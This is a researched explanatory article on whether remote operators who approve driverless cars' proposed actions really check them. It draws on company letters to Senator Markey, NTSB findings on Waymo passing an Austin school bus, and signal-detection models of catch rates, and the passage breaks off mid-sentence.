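# Rubber-stamping when remote operators confirm actions proposed by robots

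## What does a remote operator confirm, and why does the robot ask?

A remote operator works away from a robot and answers its requests for help. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks call these operators remote assistance agents, fleet response agents or tacticians, among other titles. The robot does most of its work alone, but when its software cannot resolve a situation, such as a dead traffic light or a lane full of cones, it sends the operator pictures of the scene with a question or a plan. A proposal is the plan, manoeuvre or interpretation of the scene that the robot suggests, and a confirmation is the operator's approval of it or an answer that allows the robot to act.

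A confirmation adds safety only if the operator is less likely to approve a wrong proposal than a right one. Otherwise the approval is nominal, or a rubber stamp, and the robot might as well have gone ahead by itself. Careful and careless approvals leave the same log entry, so the log can't be used to tell them apart.

The fullest public accounts of remote operators' work concern road vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied about their driverless cars by late March. The replies are the companies' own accounts, and they leave gaps. All seven refused to disclose how often their operators step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical summary of the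 replies by Markey's office.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the most detail on these requests. Its *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern and might either shift the lane or close it. The car asks a remote agent to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close.

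Software then sends each request only to a free agent certified for that type of request, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. Agents do not watch particular cars between requests, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses, so the agent who receives the cone question has seen nothing of the trip until then. To catch up, the agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and view a three-dimensional picture of what the car detects around it.

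On average, the reply reaches the car within seconds. That includes the time to transmit in both directions and the time the agent takes to look at the scene and type or click an answer. Transmission is a small part of the total, with a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

Meanwhile, the car's driving system keeps planning from its sensor data. Waymo told Markey that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests this way, before an agent answers. Some requests are not strictly necessary, since the car may send one even when it could proceed with confidence.

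When an agent answers, the car compares the answer with its own view of the road and follows, delays or rejects it. In a filmed case cited in Waymo's letter, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. After each request, the agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request from another car.

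Some requests do not fit this account, in which the operator's answer is one more input that the car can do without. Waymo (2026) described an example in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services. When a traffic signal has lost power, the car normally treats the crossing as a four-way stop, but in some cases it asks an agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and waits for the reply. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, such requests piled up and some cars stood still at the crossings.

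Waymo uses the word "advice" both when the car would have found its own way and when it is waiting for the operator. A careless click changes little in the first case, but it sets the car in motion in the second.

The car also has limited ability to check the agent's answer. Its sensors can detect a cyclist in its path whatever the agent says. But if the car asked for help because its software could not settle what a light or sign meant, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong reply. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car drove past a school bus that had its stop arms out after an agent wrongly answered "No" to a question about the bus's signals, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, but this is more credible for obstacles than for the meaning of signals.

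### Why the vehicle sends a request at all

Companies mostly say the robot asks because the situation is ambiguous. May Mobility's letter gives a more exact reason. Its agents help by "suggesting or approving driving choices" that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. A vehicle in that position may have a workable way round a parked van but still needs permission to take it.

Waymo gives a similar example. Its cars do not ordinarily cross private driveways, but on a blocked, narrow street an agent's guidance lets the car use one to make room for a truck. Such a confirmation relaxes a limit that engineers set beforehand, so an inattentive approval removes an existing restriction as well as failing to add a check.

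The mix of requests changes as the software improves. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles. After its engineers improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, that share fell to about 6%. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions or break down the other 94%. Odder scenes presumably now take up more of the agents' time, but the letter does not include enough data to confirm this.

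Designers choose how readily a vehicle sends requests, and *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes the tradeoff. Frequent requests require more staff and can delay trips, but with too few, the vehicle may do something dangerous under automated control. If managers count requests against the software, they create pressure to suppress requests that are needed for safety.

Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, also points out that the vehicle requests help only when its software detects that it can't handle a situation. If the software misreads a scene with full confidence, it sends no request, so even an operator who answers every request correctly can't catch the error.

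### Four forms a request can take

The simplest request is a yes/no question about the scene, such as the one about the dark traffic signal. Waymo's agents also do easy checks, such as whether a car is occupied or clean. The operator judges a fact and the car works out the manoeuvre, so the person who clicks "yes" may have no particular path in mind.

A robot may instead propose a single plan for the operator to approve. Motional's letter describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup and drop-off area. The car stops safely and sends the remote agent some context and "a proposed plan". The agent can approve the plan or suggest a different path, such as changing lanes twice in a row and using the outer lane to get around a blocked stretch instead of waiting for the traffic to clear.

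Of the four forms, this one probably makes rubber-stamping easiest, because agreeing takes one action, while disagreeing requires the agent to think of something better. The effects of rubber-stamping can also outlast the trip. Motional wrote that plans reviewed by humans, combined with data from the vehicle, can become "high-confidence training data" for its software. A wrong plan that an agent approved without proper scrutiny could then enter that data with a human's endorsement.

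Choosing among several answers gives the operator more control than confirming a single proposal, but less than drawing an answer freely. ABC15, a television station in Arizona, reports that Waymo's cars can send remote operators multiple-choice questions. Multiple options make the operator compare answers, which a single proposal does not. But the list may not contain the right answer, and an operator busy picking the best option may not notice.

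Finally, the operator can draw the path. The New York Times described this at Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, in a passage reproduced in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*. When a car encounters a construction zone it has not seen before, an alert appears in a small coloured window on the technician's screen. The technician draws a line with the mouse, and the car receives it as a new route around the works. Waymo's agents can also propose a path in the most complex cases.

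When the operator draws the path, the vehicle checks the operator's proposal, so the operator has nothing to rubber-stamp. The operator can still draw a bad path, and whether the vehicle detects the problem depends on the same sensors as before.

### What each company lets its operators do

The seven replies use similar language, and a quick reader could take them for seven descriptions of one job. The details differ.

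| Company | Its name for the operator | What the operator may do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Remote assistance specialist | Give information or advice when a truck sends a trigger | No |
| May Mobility | Remote assistance agent | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | No |
| Motional | Remote vehicle assistance agent | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another; in limited cases direct it to move or stop | No |
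| Nuro | Remote assistant | Give "limited, structured input" in unusual situations | No |
| Tesla | Remote assistance operator | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car forward or back, reboot systems | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Remote assistance agent | Answer questions, suggest lanes and paths | No; a tool for prompting a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph had seen use only in training by February 2026 |
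| Zoox | TeleGuidance tactician | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |

Of these companies, only May Mobility and Motional explicitly describe an operator who approves the vehicle's own plan. Aurora's trucks receive suggestions from remote specialists and follow them only if they can do so safely. If no specialist responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Interiano compares the specialists to the dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers. Waymo's head of operations, a former Navy pilot, rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a whole journey and Waymo's agents do not.

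Tesla differs most from the others. Its operators can change the car's trajectory and issue direct commands, and if every other option has failed, they can drive the car remotely, starting from a standstill. Steering a car from a distance, even at no more than 10 mph, is a different job from approving a plan. "Remote assistance" is an imprecise term because a company can assign both jobs to the same person.

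Zoox's tacticians give guidance on request, like Waymo's, but according to Zoox's letter, TeleGuidance also monitors the robotaxis in the fleet. NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, had required similar oversight in an exemption that ran until August 2026. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, attentive and ready to make each vehicle stop or pull over. Zoox tacticians therefore had to notice problems even when the car had not asked for help, as well as respond to its requests.

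### An interface that recommends the answer

A Waymo patent application, *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025), describes a screen on which the computer has already worked out what the operator might want to say.

When the vehicle's systems fail to find a trajectory that meets their confidence threshold, the vehicle sends its location, sensor data and candidate trajectories to the operator's computer. The computer may drop candidates with low confidence, generate others, or run simulations until one passes a success threshold. It then draws the remaining candidates over a picture of the road ahead, possibly coloured by confidence. The operator selects one, and the computer sends the vehicle instructions based on it. In another version, the computer recommends a strategy drawn from trajectories that worked for earlier vehicles at the same spot,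 and the operator approves, rejects or modifies it.

In the worked example, a car has broken down in the middle of an intersection and is blocking the Waymo. The screen shows two paths. Path A goes around the stranded car and back onto the original route, with a stated confidence of 94% and an extra 15 minutes of travel. Path B turns down another street, with a stated confidence of 98% and a longer time to the destination, 25 minutes.

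The display also shows the vehicle's predictions of where other road users will go. Here the software has wrongly predicted that the stranded car will move, and the operator can suppress that prediction and get new paths. This matters for nominal confirmation because the operator can see and correct the assumption behind a proposal, as well as reject the proposal itself.

The percentages deserve some suspicion because they show the vehicle's own confidence in performing each path, right beside the options that the operator is supposed to judge. The filter also limits the operator's choice, since the operator cannot pick a trajectory that the software has already removed, although the application also allows for a notice that none of the proposals is good enough.

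Winter and Nihalani state that the guidance is meant to speed up assistance, in some instances so much that help arrives before the vehicle has stopped. As a result, one person "may be able to assist more vehicles". Speed also matters for safety, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But some of the time saved is time the operator would have spent studying the scene unaided, and the application reports no test of how many wrong proposals operators catch with such a screen.

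None of this shows what Waymo's agents use today. A patent application describes what a company wants to protect, and Winter and Nihalani note that their examples are not meant to be limiting.

### Consent, exception and driving

In 1978, long before robotaxis, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea robots at MIT, set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine acting without regard to anyone. In a later version, which Sheridan wrote with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, a machine at level three narrows the options to a few, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level six it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time.

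Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, gave two kinds of human oversight the names still used for them. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects in time.

Consent and exception differ in practice when the operator does nothing. Under consent the robot stays where it is, as the cars did at San Francisco's dark signals, while under exception it proceeds. An inattentive operator can therefore let a wrong action through under exception without doing anything, but under consent would still have to click to approve it.

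Motional's proposed plan is management by consent, and so are Waymo's confirmation requests at dark traffic signals. A Zoox tactician who watches the fleet and can stop a vehicle manages by exception. Waymo's ordinary requests fit neither term well, because the car may proceed before the operator answers and may reject the answer.

The old scale also has no place for a machine that checks the human. Motional's car rechecks the road at the moment of execution and will not proceed if, for example, an object has entered the planned path. But the operator and the car can each rely on the other's check. The operator may approve quickly, expecting the car to refuse anything unsafe, while the car may proceed despite something it could not resolve because a person has approved. Experiments and incident records are needed to establish how often this happens.

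The categories fit other robots fairly well. A warehouse arm that sends a photograph of a bin with a suggested grip, then waits for approval, would work by consent. So would a sidewalk delivery robot that stops at the kerb until someone lets it cross. A drone that flies its planned route while a pilot watches for a reason to call it back works by exception. A humanoid robot whose arms follow a distant person's movements is under remote control, so there is no proposal to confirm. Winter and Nihalani list aircraft, farm equipment, golf carts and "robot devices" among the machines their method could serve.

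The stakes and the time available for an answer differ between robots. A wrong grip may drop a parcel, and a drone in the air cannot wait for an answer as long as a parked car can. The letters to Markey cover only cars and trucks, so they support conclusions about other robots only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

Companies draw a firm line between confirming and driving. Interiano cites a 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, that defines remote assistance as giving the driving system information or advice from a distance. The definition excludes the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road and responding to it. In 2025 Waymo had the certification firm TÜV SÜD audit its programme, partly to verify that its agents' work fits that definition of assistance. The newsletter Changing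 Lanes defends the distinction on the grounds that the car requests input from a trusted source, checks the reply against its own perception, and remains responsible for what it does.

Koopman thinks the line between remote assistance and driving is in the wrong place, and would count any assistance that involves vehicle motion as driving. The argument is based on a San Francisco case in which an assistant reported a red light as green and the Waymo entered the intersection, where it was involved in a mishap with a crossing vehicle. Koopman observes that whoever decides to enter against a red light normally counts as the driver. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, a piece based on work with the journalist Junko Yoshida, Koopman extends this point to judging whether a car may pass a stopped school bus.

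The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that Waymo's agents do not steer the cars. They disagree about whether a person who supplies the one fact a manoeuvre depends on has taken part in the driving, and the answer may determine who is legally responsible. Koopman's description is more useful when considering the quality of the check. An agent who answers "green" has decided whether the car goes at that moment, and a company that regards the answer as mere advice has less reason to find out how often it is wrong.

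## What do deployed fleets show about wrong approvals?

In at least two publicly documented events, a remote operator gave a driverless Waymo car a wrong answer about a signal, and the car then broke a traffic law. One answer concerned the lights of a school bus in Austin, and the other a traffic light in San Francisco. Two events are too few to establish how often operators err, but they do show how a wrong answer can lead to a violation. The Austin case is better documented because federal investigators have published an almost vehicle-by-vehicle account of it.

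### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March, describes the incident. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

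An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The stationary Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed on the Waymo's right, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

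Reuters reported in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) that the passing traffic prompted the Waymo to ask a remote operator. The NTSB gives only the order of events, so this causal link is plausible but unconfirmed.

The software had correctly stopped the car. The agent's answer released it, so the answer counts as a wrong confirmation. But the agent was answering a yes/no question, not clicking on a drawn path, and may not have foreseen that "No" would send the car past children who were boarding.

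The case also fits poorly with the simplest form of rubber-stamping, in which the operator agrees with everything, because an agent who always clicked "Yes" would have kept this car where it was. A habit of clicking "No" could have produced the error if most such questions concern buses with their signals off, but Waymo has not published how often they do. The wording may also have contributed, because the question combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and a "No" to either lets the car proceed.

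The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered as they did. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Both are less likely because the agent was in the US. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and the typical delay to its US centres is a fraction of a second. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a slightly old picture would probably have shown them too. The agent may instead have had a poor view of the lights, or been influenced by the four drivers who had already gone by, but no published evidence favours one of these explanations over the other.

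School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) went further than the investigators, who had not determined a cause. The NTSB described its information as preliminary and was still investigating, so it may yet cite the question's wording or the software that accepted the answer, as well as the agent. According to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, the agency later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. As of early December 2026, no later NTSB document on the cause appears to be public.

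NHTSA returned to the subject on 9 November, when it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had updated its software so that its cars would slow for school buses and stay stopped, and said it had finished the update by November 2025. Most of the incidents under review happened after that. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six.

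The January case shows one way a violation can still happen after such a fix. The car stopped and waited, but a person then told it, in effect, that it didn't need to. The number of other violations that followed a remote operator's answer is not public. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused them.

### A red light, and some cases that only look similar

In January 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco went through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator, according to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the Waymo entering the intersection. Nobody reported an injury. Koopman relies on a Forbes article for the operator's role and does not describe the car's question or what the operator could see, so we can't tell whether the operator answered carelessly or misread a bad picture.

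In both cases the wrong answer allowed the car to move. That pattern probably reflects which errors become public. An operator who says a green light is red delays the passenger, and nobody outside the company hears about it.

Other incidents involved remote staff but no wrong approval. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a student, who suffered minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the student walked to the kerb, and a remote agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until police arrived.

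That instruction to move was high-stakes, as an earlier crash involving Cruise, another robotaxi company, makes clear. The Cruise car alerted its remote centre but began pulling over without waiting for a response, with a pedestrian trapped underneath. Koopman asks readers to imagine that it had waited, and that the operator had approved the move without noticing the pedestrian. The real crash shows the danger of moving without a check, but it provides no evidence about how well an operator would have checked.

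Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed four more crash reports with NHTSA, including one classified as a remote operator collision involving a Model Y. Tesla's operators may drive a car directly, so the operator may have been steering. The classification alone does not show that the car proposed an action or that anyone approved one.

All these events involve cars on public roads. A delivery robot that asks a person whether the crossing signal is on could fail as the Austin car did, since it would also depend on the answer. The robotaxi cases can't show how often delivery robots or drones fail this way.

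### The freeway construction zones

Waymo's most serious regulatory trouble in 2026 concerned construction zones, a type of scene that its cars refer to remote agents. The public record does not show that agents had approved driving through them.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after some drove into construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On six occasions in April, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo blamed the software, which had failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

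The filing does not state whether any of these cars requested help. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone would not request help with it, so at least some of these entries probably happened without a request.

Besides updating the software, Waymo's remedy included changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car has entered a freeway construction zone. The remote agent's judgement will therefore matter more in future cases, when the car may already be among workers and equipment.

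The remedy did not end the problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos had entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another had tried to pass a police traffic break the next day. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and suspended freeway rides in every market.

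Waymo then issued another recall, which Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes as covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where police or city workers direct traffic by hand. Koopman lists reading such hand signals among the things a remote assistant might do. But the published explanations concern the cars' own behaviour, and it is unknown whether any remote agent answered a question during these incidents.

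### What seven companies disclosed

Two of Senator Markey's 14 questions could have produced evidence about wrong approvals. He asked how often vehicles call for remote assistance, and what share of those sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. He also asked for details of any crash, disengagement or near-miss to which remote assistance had contributed. The table summarises what Interiano wrote for Aurora and what the other six companies wrote in their letters.

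| Company | How often vehicles ask, or operators change the plan | Incidents to which remote help contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure; the frequency "varies" | Lists none; repeats that the truck stays in control |
| May Mobility | No figure; calls the numbers confidential and potentially misleading | Lists none; refers to NHTSA's crash data and claims confidentiality |
| Motional | Gives the share of one type of request, but no total | States that there were no such crashes or near-misses |
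| Nuro | No figure | Lists none; reports no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles |
| Tesla | Skips the question | Skips the question |
| Waymo | No figure; states that requests per mile have fallen | Withholds the information as confidential |
| Zoox | No figure | Lists none; refers to its public crash narratives |

Motional gave the only direct denial. It is useful evidence, but Markey's office notes that Motional's cars typically run with a supervisor on board. That person could prevent a wrong remote answer from causing a crash, so the clean record can't be credited to the remote agents alone.

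In its letter of 17 February, Waymo wrote that its cars "can also reject" suggestions. The letter did not mention that five weeks earlier, one had accepted a wrong answer and passed the bus in Austin. The NTSB published its account of that case two weeks after the letter.

The companies' reasons for withholding request rates have some merit. May Mobility argues that the figures can't be compared between companies because they lack a common standard. One company may indeed set its cars to ask for help at the slightest uncertainty, while another has them ask only when stuck. Waymo adds that its raw number of requests doesn't matter for judging its driving system, because its cars often ask and then resolve the situation themselves. Markey's office disagrees, arguing that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy.

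Both sides are arguing about how much the cars depend on people. The number of requests a company receives doesn't show how well it handles them.

### Why there is no public catch rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that operators reject or correct. People outside the companies know neither the number caught nor the total. They know of only a handful of misses, which appeared in crash reports or were filmed. The public doesn't see when an operator catches a wrong proposal, because the trip continues.

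Two known misses are consistent with almost any catch rate, because the number of wrong proposals Waymo's agents faced is unknown. Two misses would mean a catch rate of 80% if there were 10 wrong proposals and 99.98% if there were 10,000. There were probably more than two misses, so the actual rate in each case would probably be lower.

Some mistakes are more likely to be noticed than others. Koopman points out that the school bus reports come mainly from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras, whereas the reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. An agent's wrong answer about a dark traffic signal at three in the morning would probably go unseen. Zoox told Markey that its public narratives would reveal any part its operators played in a "reportable event", but those are crash reports, so they would omit a case like the one in Austin, where the Waymo hit nothing.

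Even full answers to Markey would not have shown how often operators approve wrong plans. Suppose a company had disclosed that its operators change 2% of the plans they receive. If 2% of the plans were wrong and the operators changed exactly those, they would be catching every wrong plan. If 10% were wrong, they would be missing at least four in every five. The rate is 2% in both cases because it measures how often operators disagree with the car, not how many wrong plans they catch.

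To calculate a catch rate, someone has to review a sample of requests and decide the right answer to each. Several companies review samples of sessions internally, and Waymo scores its agents on correctness, so it may well have something close to a catch rate. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and no company has voluntarily disclosed its catch rate.

### Can the vehicle reject a wrong answer?

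How reliably vehicles refuse unsafe advice depends on what the operator got wrong. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles always refuse it, and if that were so, the catch rate would hardly matter.

The assurance is reasonable for obstacles because the car's sensors work independently of the agent. Waymo says it validates in every software release that the car refuses unsafe path suggestions.

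Working sensors do not guarantee that a car will act on what they detect. Koopman cites a Cruise car that hit a city bus because its camera-based software overrode the laser sensor's detection, and a Waymo that hit a utility pole because of a different software defect. Neither crash is attributed to a remote operator's answer.

An answer about what a signal means is harder to check, because the car can compare it only with the uncertain reading that made it ask. Some arithmetic shows how weak that check is. Suppose the car gives a probability *p* that a bus's signals are active, and its software assumes that agents answer wrongly one time in 100. After the agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is

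0.01*p* / (0.01*p* + 0.99(1 − *p*)).

If the car started with a 50% probability that the signals were active, the agent's "No" lowers it to 1%. A starting probability of 90% falls to about 8%. The car would have to start at 99% for the answer to leave it at 50%, and at 99% it would have had little need to ask.

No company has published how its software combines the two readings, so the numbers are only an illustration. They show that the strength of the veto is partly a design choice. An engineer could require much stronger evidence before a car passes a bus than before it changes lanes around a parked van. With that rule, one agent's "No" might not be enough for the car to pass the bus, whereas in Austin a single "No" apparently was enough.

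The companies' assurances obscure this difference. Waymo wrote in its letter that its car is designed to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe", but the Austin agent did not suggest a path. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". A robotaxi can only compare the guidance with its own perception, which has failed in the cases that matter most.

Markey's office concluded that the Austin case "casts doubt" on the companies' assurance in general. That is slightly too broad, since the case is not evidence against the claim about obstacles. But an error about a signal can endanger other road users, as it did the moped rider in San Francisco. By then the car's obstacle detection is the last protection, and it has less time to work.

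Waymo's other arguments deserve weight. A wrong answer does no harm if the car has already resolved the question itself, which it does for the vast majority of requests, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. When the car requests help despite being confident, it can weigh the agent's answer against its own assessment. It never waits for a person before acting to avoid a collision.

These points reduce the number of answers that matter, but the requests still open when the agent replies are likely to include the ones the software found hardest. There could also be many of them. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week in February 2026, so if one trip in 100 included a question the car could not settle alone, agents would decide about 4,000 such questions a week. Waymo has not disclosed the real number.

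Waymo's strongest evidence is its overall safety record. It reports 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million fully autonomous miles. That figure includes any harm from its agents' wrong answers, so those answers can't have caused many serious crashes. It is much less informative about errors that happened to hurt nobody, and it would not include the Austin car's trip past the school bus.

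## How can one tell a real check from a nominal one?

An operator's approval rate alone doesn't show whether the operator is really checking. Suppose two operators each review the same 1,000 robot proposals, 20 of which are wrong, and each approves 98% of them. One rejects 20 proposals at random and catches, on average, 0.4 of the wrong ones. The other rejects exactly the 20 wrong ones.

The approval rate, the share of all proposals that an operator approves, is the easiest figure to take from a log, but it can't distinguish an operator who checks each proposal from one who approves without looking. Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. If it rises from 95% to 99%, the software may be making fewer mistakes or the operators may have stopped looking.

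### Two rates instead of one

To tell the two operators apart, someone has to find out which proposals were wrong, then calculate the catch rate, *h*, and the false rejection rate, *f*, which is the share of correct proposals that the operator rejects. The random rejecter scores 2% on both, while the perfect operator has a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of zero.

If *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, the approval rate is

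1 − *ph* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

When few of the robot's proposals are wrong, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how the operator treats correct ones. It is therefore a poor measure of how often the operator catches errors.

A confirmation is nominal when *h* is close to *f*, meaning that the operator's decision hardly depends on whether the proposal is right. This is true of operators who approve everything, reject at random, or refuse everything, although refusing everything would stop the fleet.

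The ratio (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*) shows how close a check is to being nominal, where *h* is the share of wrong proposals the operator rejects and *f* is the share of correct proposals the operator rejects. Multiplying the odds that a proposal was wrong before review by this ratio gives the odds that it is wrong once approved. At a ratio of 1, approval leaves the odds unchanged. An operator who rejects 90% of wrong proposals and 5% of correct ones has a ratio of about 0.1, so an approved proposal has about a tenth of the original odds of being wrong.

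The remaining danger also depends on how many errors the robots make. Of *N* proposals, operators let through *N*·*p*·(1 − *h*) wrong ones, where *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong and *h* is the share of those that operators catch. If robots send 100,000 proposals, 1% of them wrong, and operators catch 90% of the errors, 100 wrong proposals get through. If engineers then improve the software until only 0.1% of proposals are wrong, but the operators stop checking because they rarely see an error, all 100 wrong proposals get through, as many as before. Not all of them cause harm, since the robot may refuse to act or the street may be empty.

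Answers to yes/no questions about the scene have to be classified as approvals or rejections before these rates apply. The simplest way is to treat each question as a proposal to go, and any answer that releases the robot as an approval. In the Austin school bus case the releasing answer was "No", so a system that counted only "Yes" clicks as approvals would have recorded the operator's error as a rejection.

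### Why a careful operator still approves wrong proposals

Operators can't catch every bad proposal without also rejecting some good ones, because some wrong plans look fine on a screen and some correct ones look odd. Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff mathematically, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI.

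In the basic version of the theory, a number, *x*, represents how wrong a proposal looks to the operator. For correct proposals, *x* follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong proposals, the curve has the same shape, but its mean is higher by an amount called the sensitivity, *d′*. An operator with a *d′* of 0 can't tell correct proposals from wrong ones. With a *d′* of 2, the means are two standard deviations apart, but the curves still overlap.

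The operator rejects every proposal that looks worse than a cut-off. With the cut-off halfway between the two means, an operator with a *d′* of 2 catches 84% of wrong proposals and rejects 16% of correct ones. A lower cut-off raises both figures.

The best cut-off depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Rejecting makes sense when the expected cost of approving is higher, which happens when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong proposal as from a correct one, where

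β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss).

For the two bell curves above, the cut-off is then *x* = *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates the best criterion from the same quantities.

If *d′* is 2 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, an ideal operator would perform as follows.

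| Share of proposals that are wrong | β | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate | Wrong proposals let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 99% | 58% | 38% | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 83% | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 | 44% | 1.6% | 98% | 0.6 |

The operator's eyesight and skill are the same in every row. When one proposal in ten is wrong, the operator should be suspicious enough to reject more than half of the good ones. When only one in 1,000 is wrong, the same operator should let more than half of the errors through. The robots in the bottom row make a hundredth as many errors as those in the top row, but the number of errors that reach the street falls by only about 60%.

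Relaxing is still the right choice on these assumptions. If a false rejection counts as one unit of loss, the operator in the bottom row loses about 72 units per 1,000 proposals, compared with 100 for approving everything and about 580 for keeping the strict cut-off from the top row. So some rubber-stamping is rational even for someone who weighs the errors as the public would.

Operators may not weigh misses and false rejections that way. Every rejection takes time and shows up at once in a manager's figures, while most misses probably never come to light. If a miss feels only ten times as bad as a false rejection, and one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the operator's best personal strategy is to catch about 10% of wrong proposals and reject about one correct proposal in 2,000. That operator would approve 99.9% of proposals, and the check would be close to nominal even without laziness or bad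 faith.

These results come from a simple model that treats every miss as equally bad and holds *d′* fixed, although *d′* probably depends on how long the operator looks. Real operators also don't compute β, and they can only guess how often the robot is wrong.

The operator's sensitivity (*d′*) to errors in the robot's proposals may also be lower than a general skills test would suggest. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the person and the machine as two detectors, each with its own sensitivity. A robot's software has usually discarded the plans it could recognise as bad, so the wrong ones that remain tend to look good, at least to the software.

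The model is useful mainly because it separates two causes of a low catch rate. Operators may be unable to tell right proposals from wrong ones, in which case they need a better view or more training. Or they may be able to tell but demand too much evidence before rejecting, in which case a sharper camera won't help much. Their ability to tell the difference, *d′*, is *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *h* is the catch rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on the bell curve.

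A reviewer's accuracy can change because the reviewer has become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, or just more likely to reject any recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about language models that accept or reject recommendations with planted errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on people using AI, which usually measures accuracy and agreement with the machine. Neither measure shows whether the system's design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

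### How many wrong proposals a measurement needs

Estimating a catch rate takes a lot of wrong proposals. For a margin of error *e* at 95% confidence, the number is about

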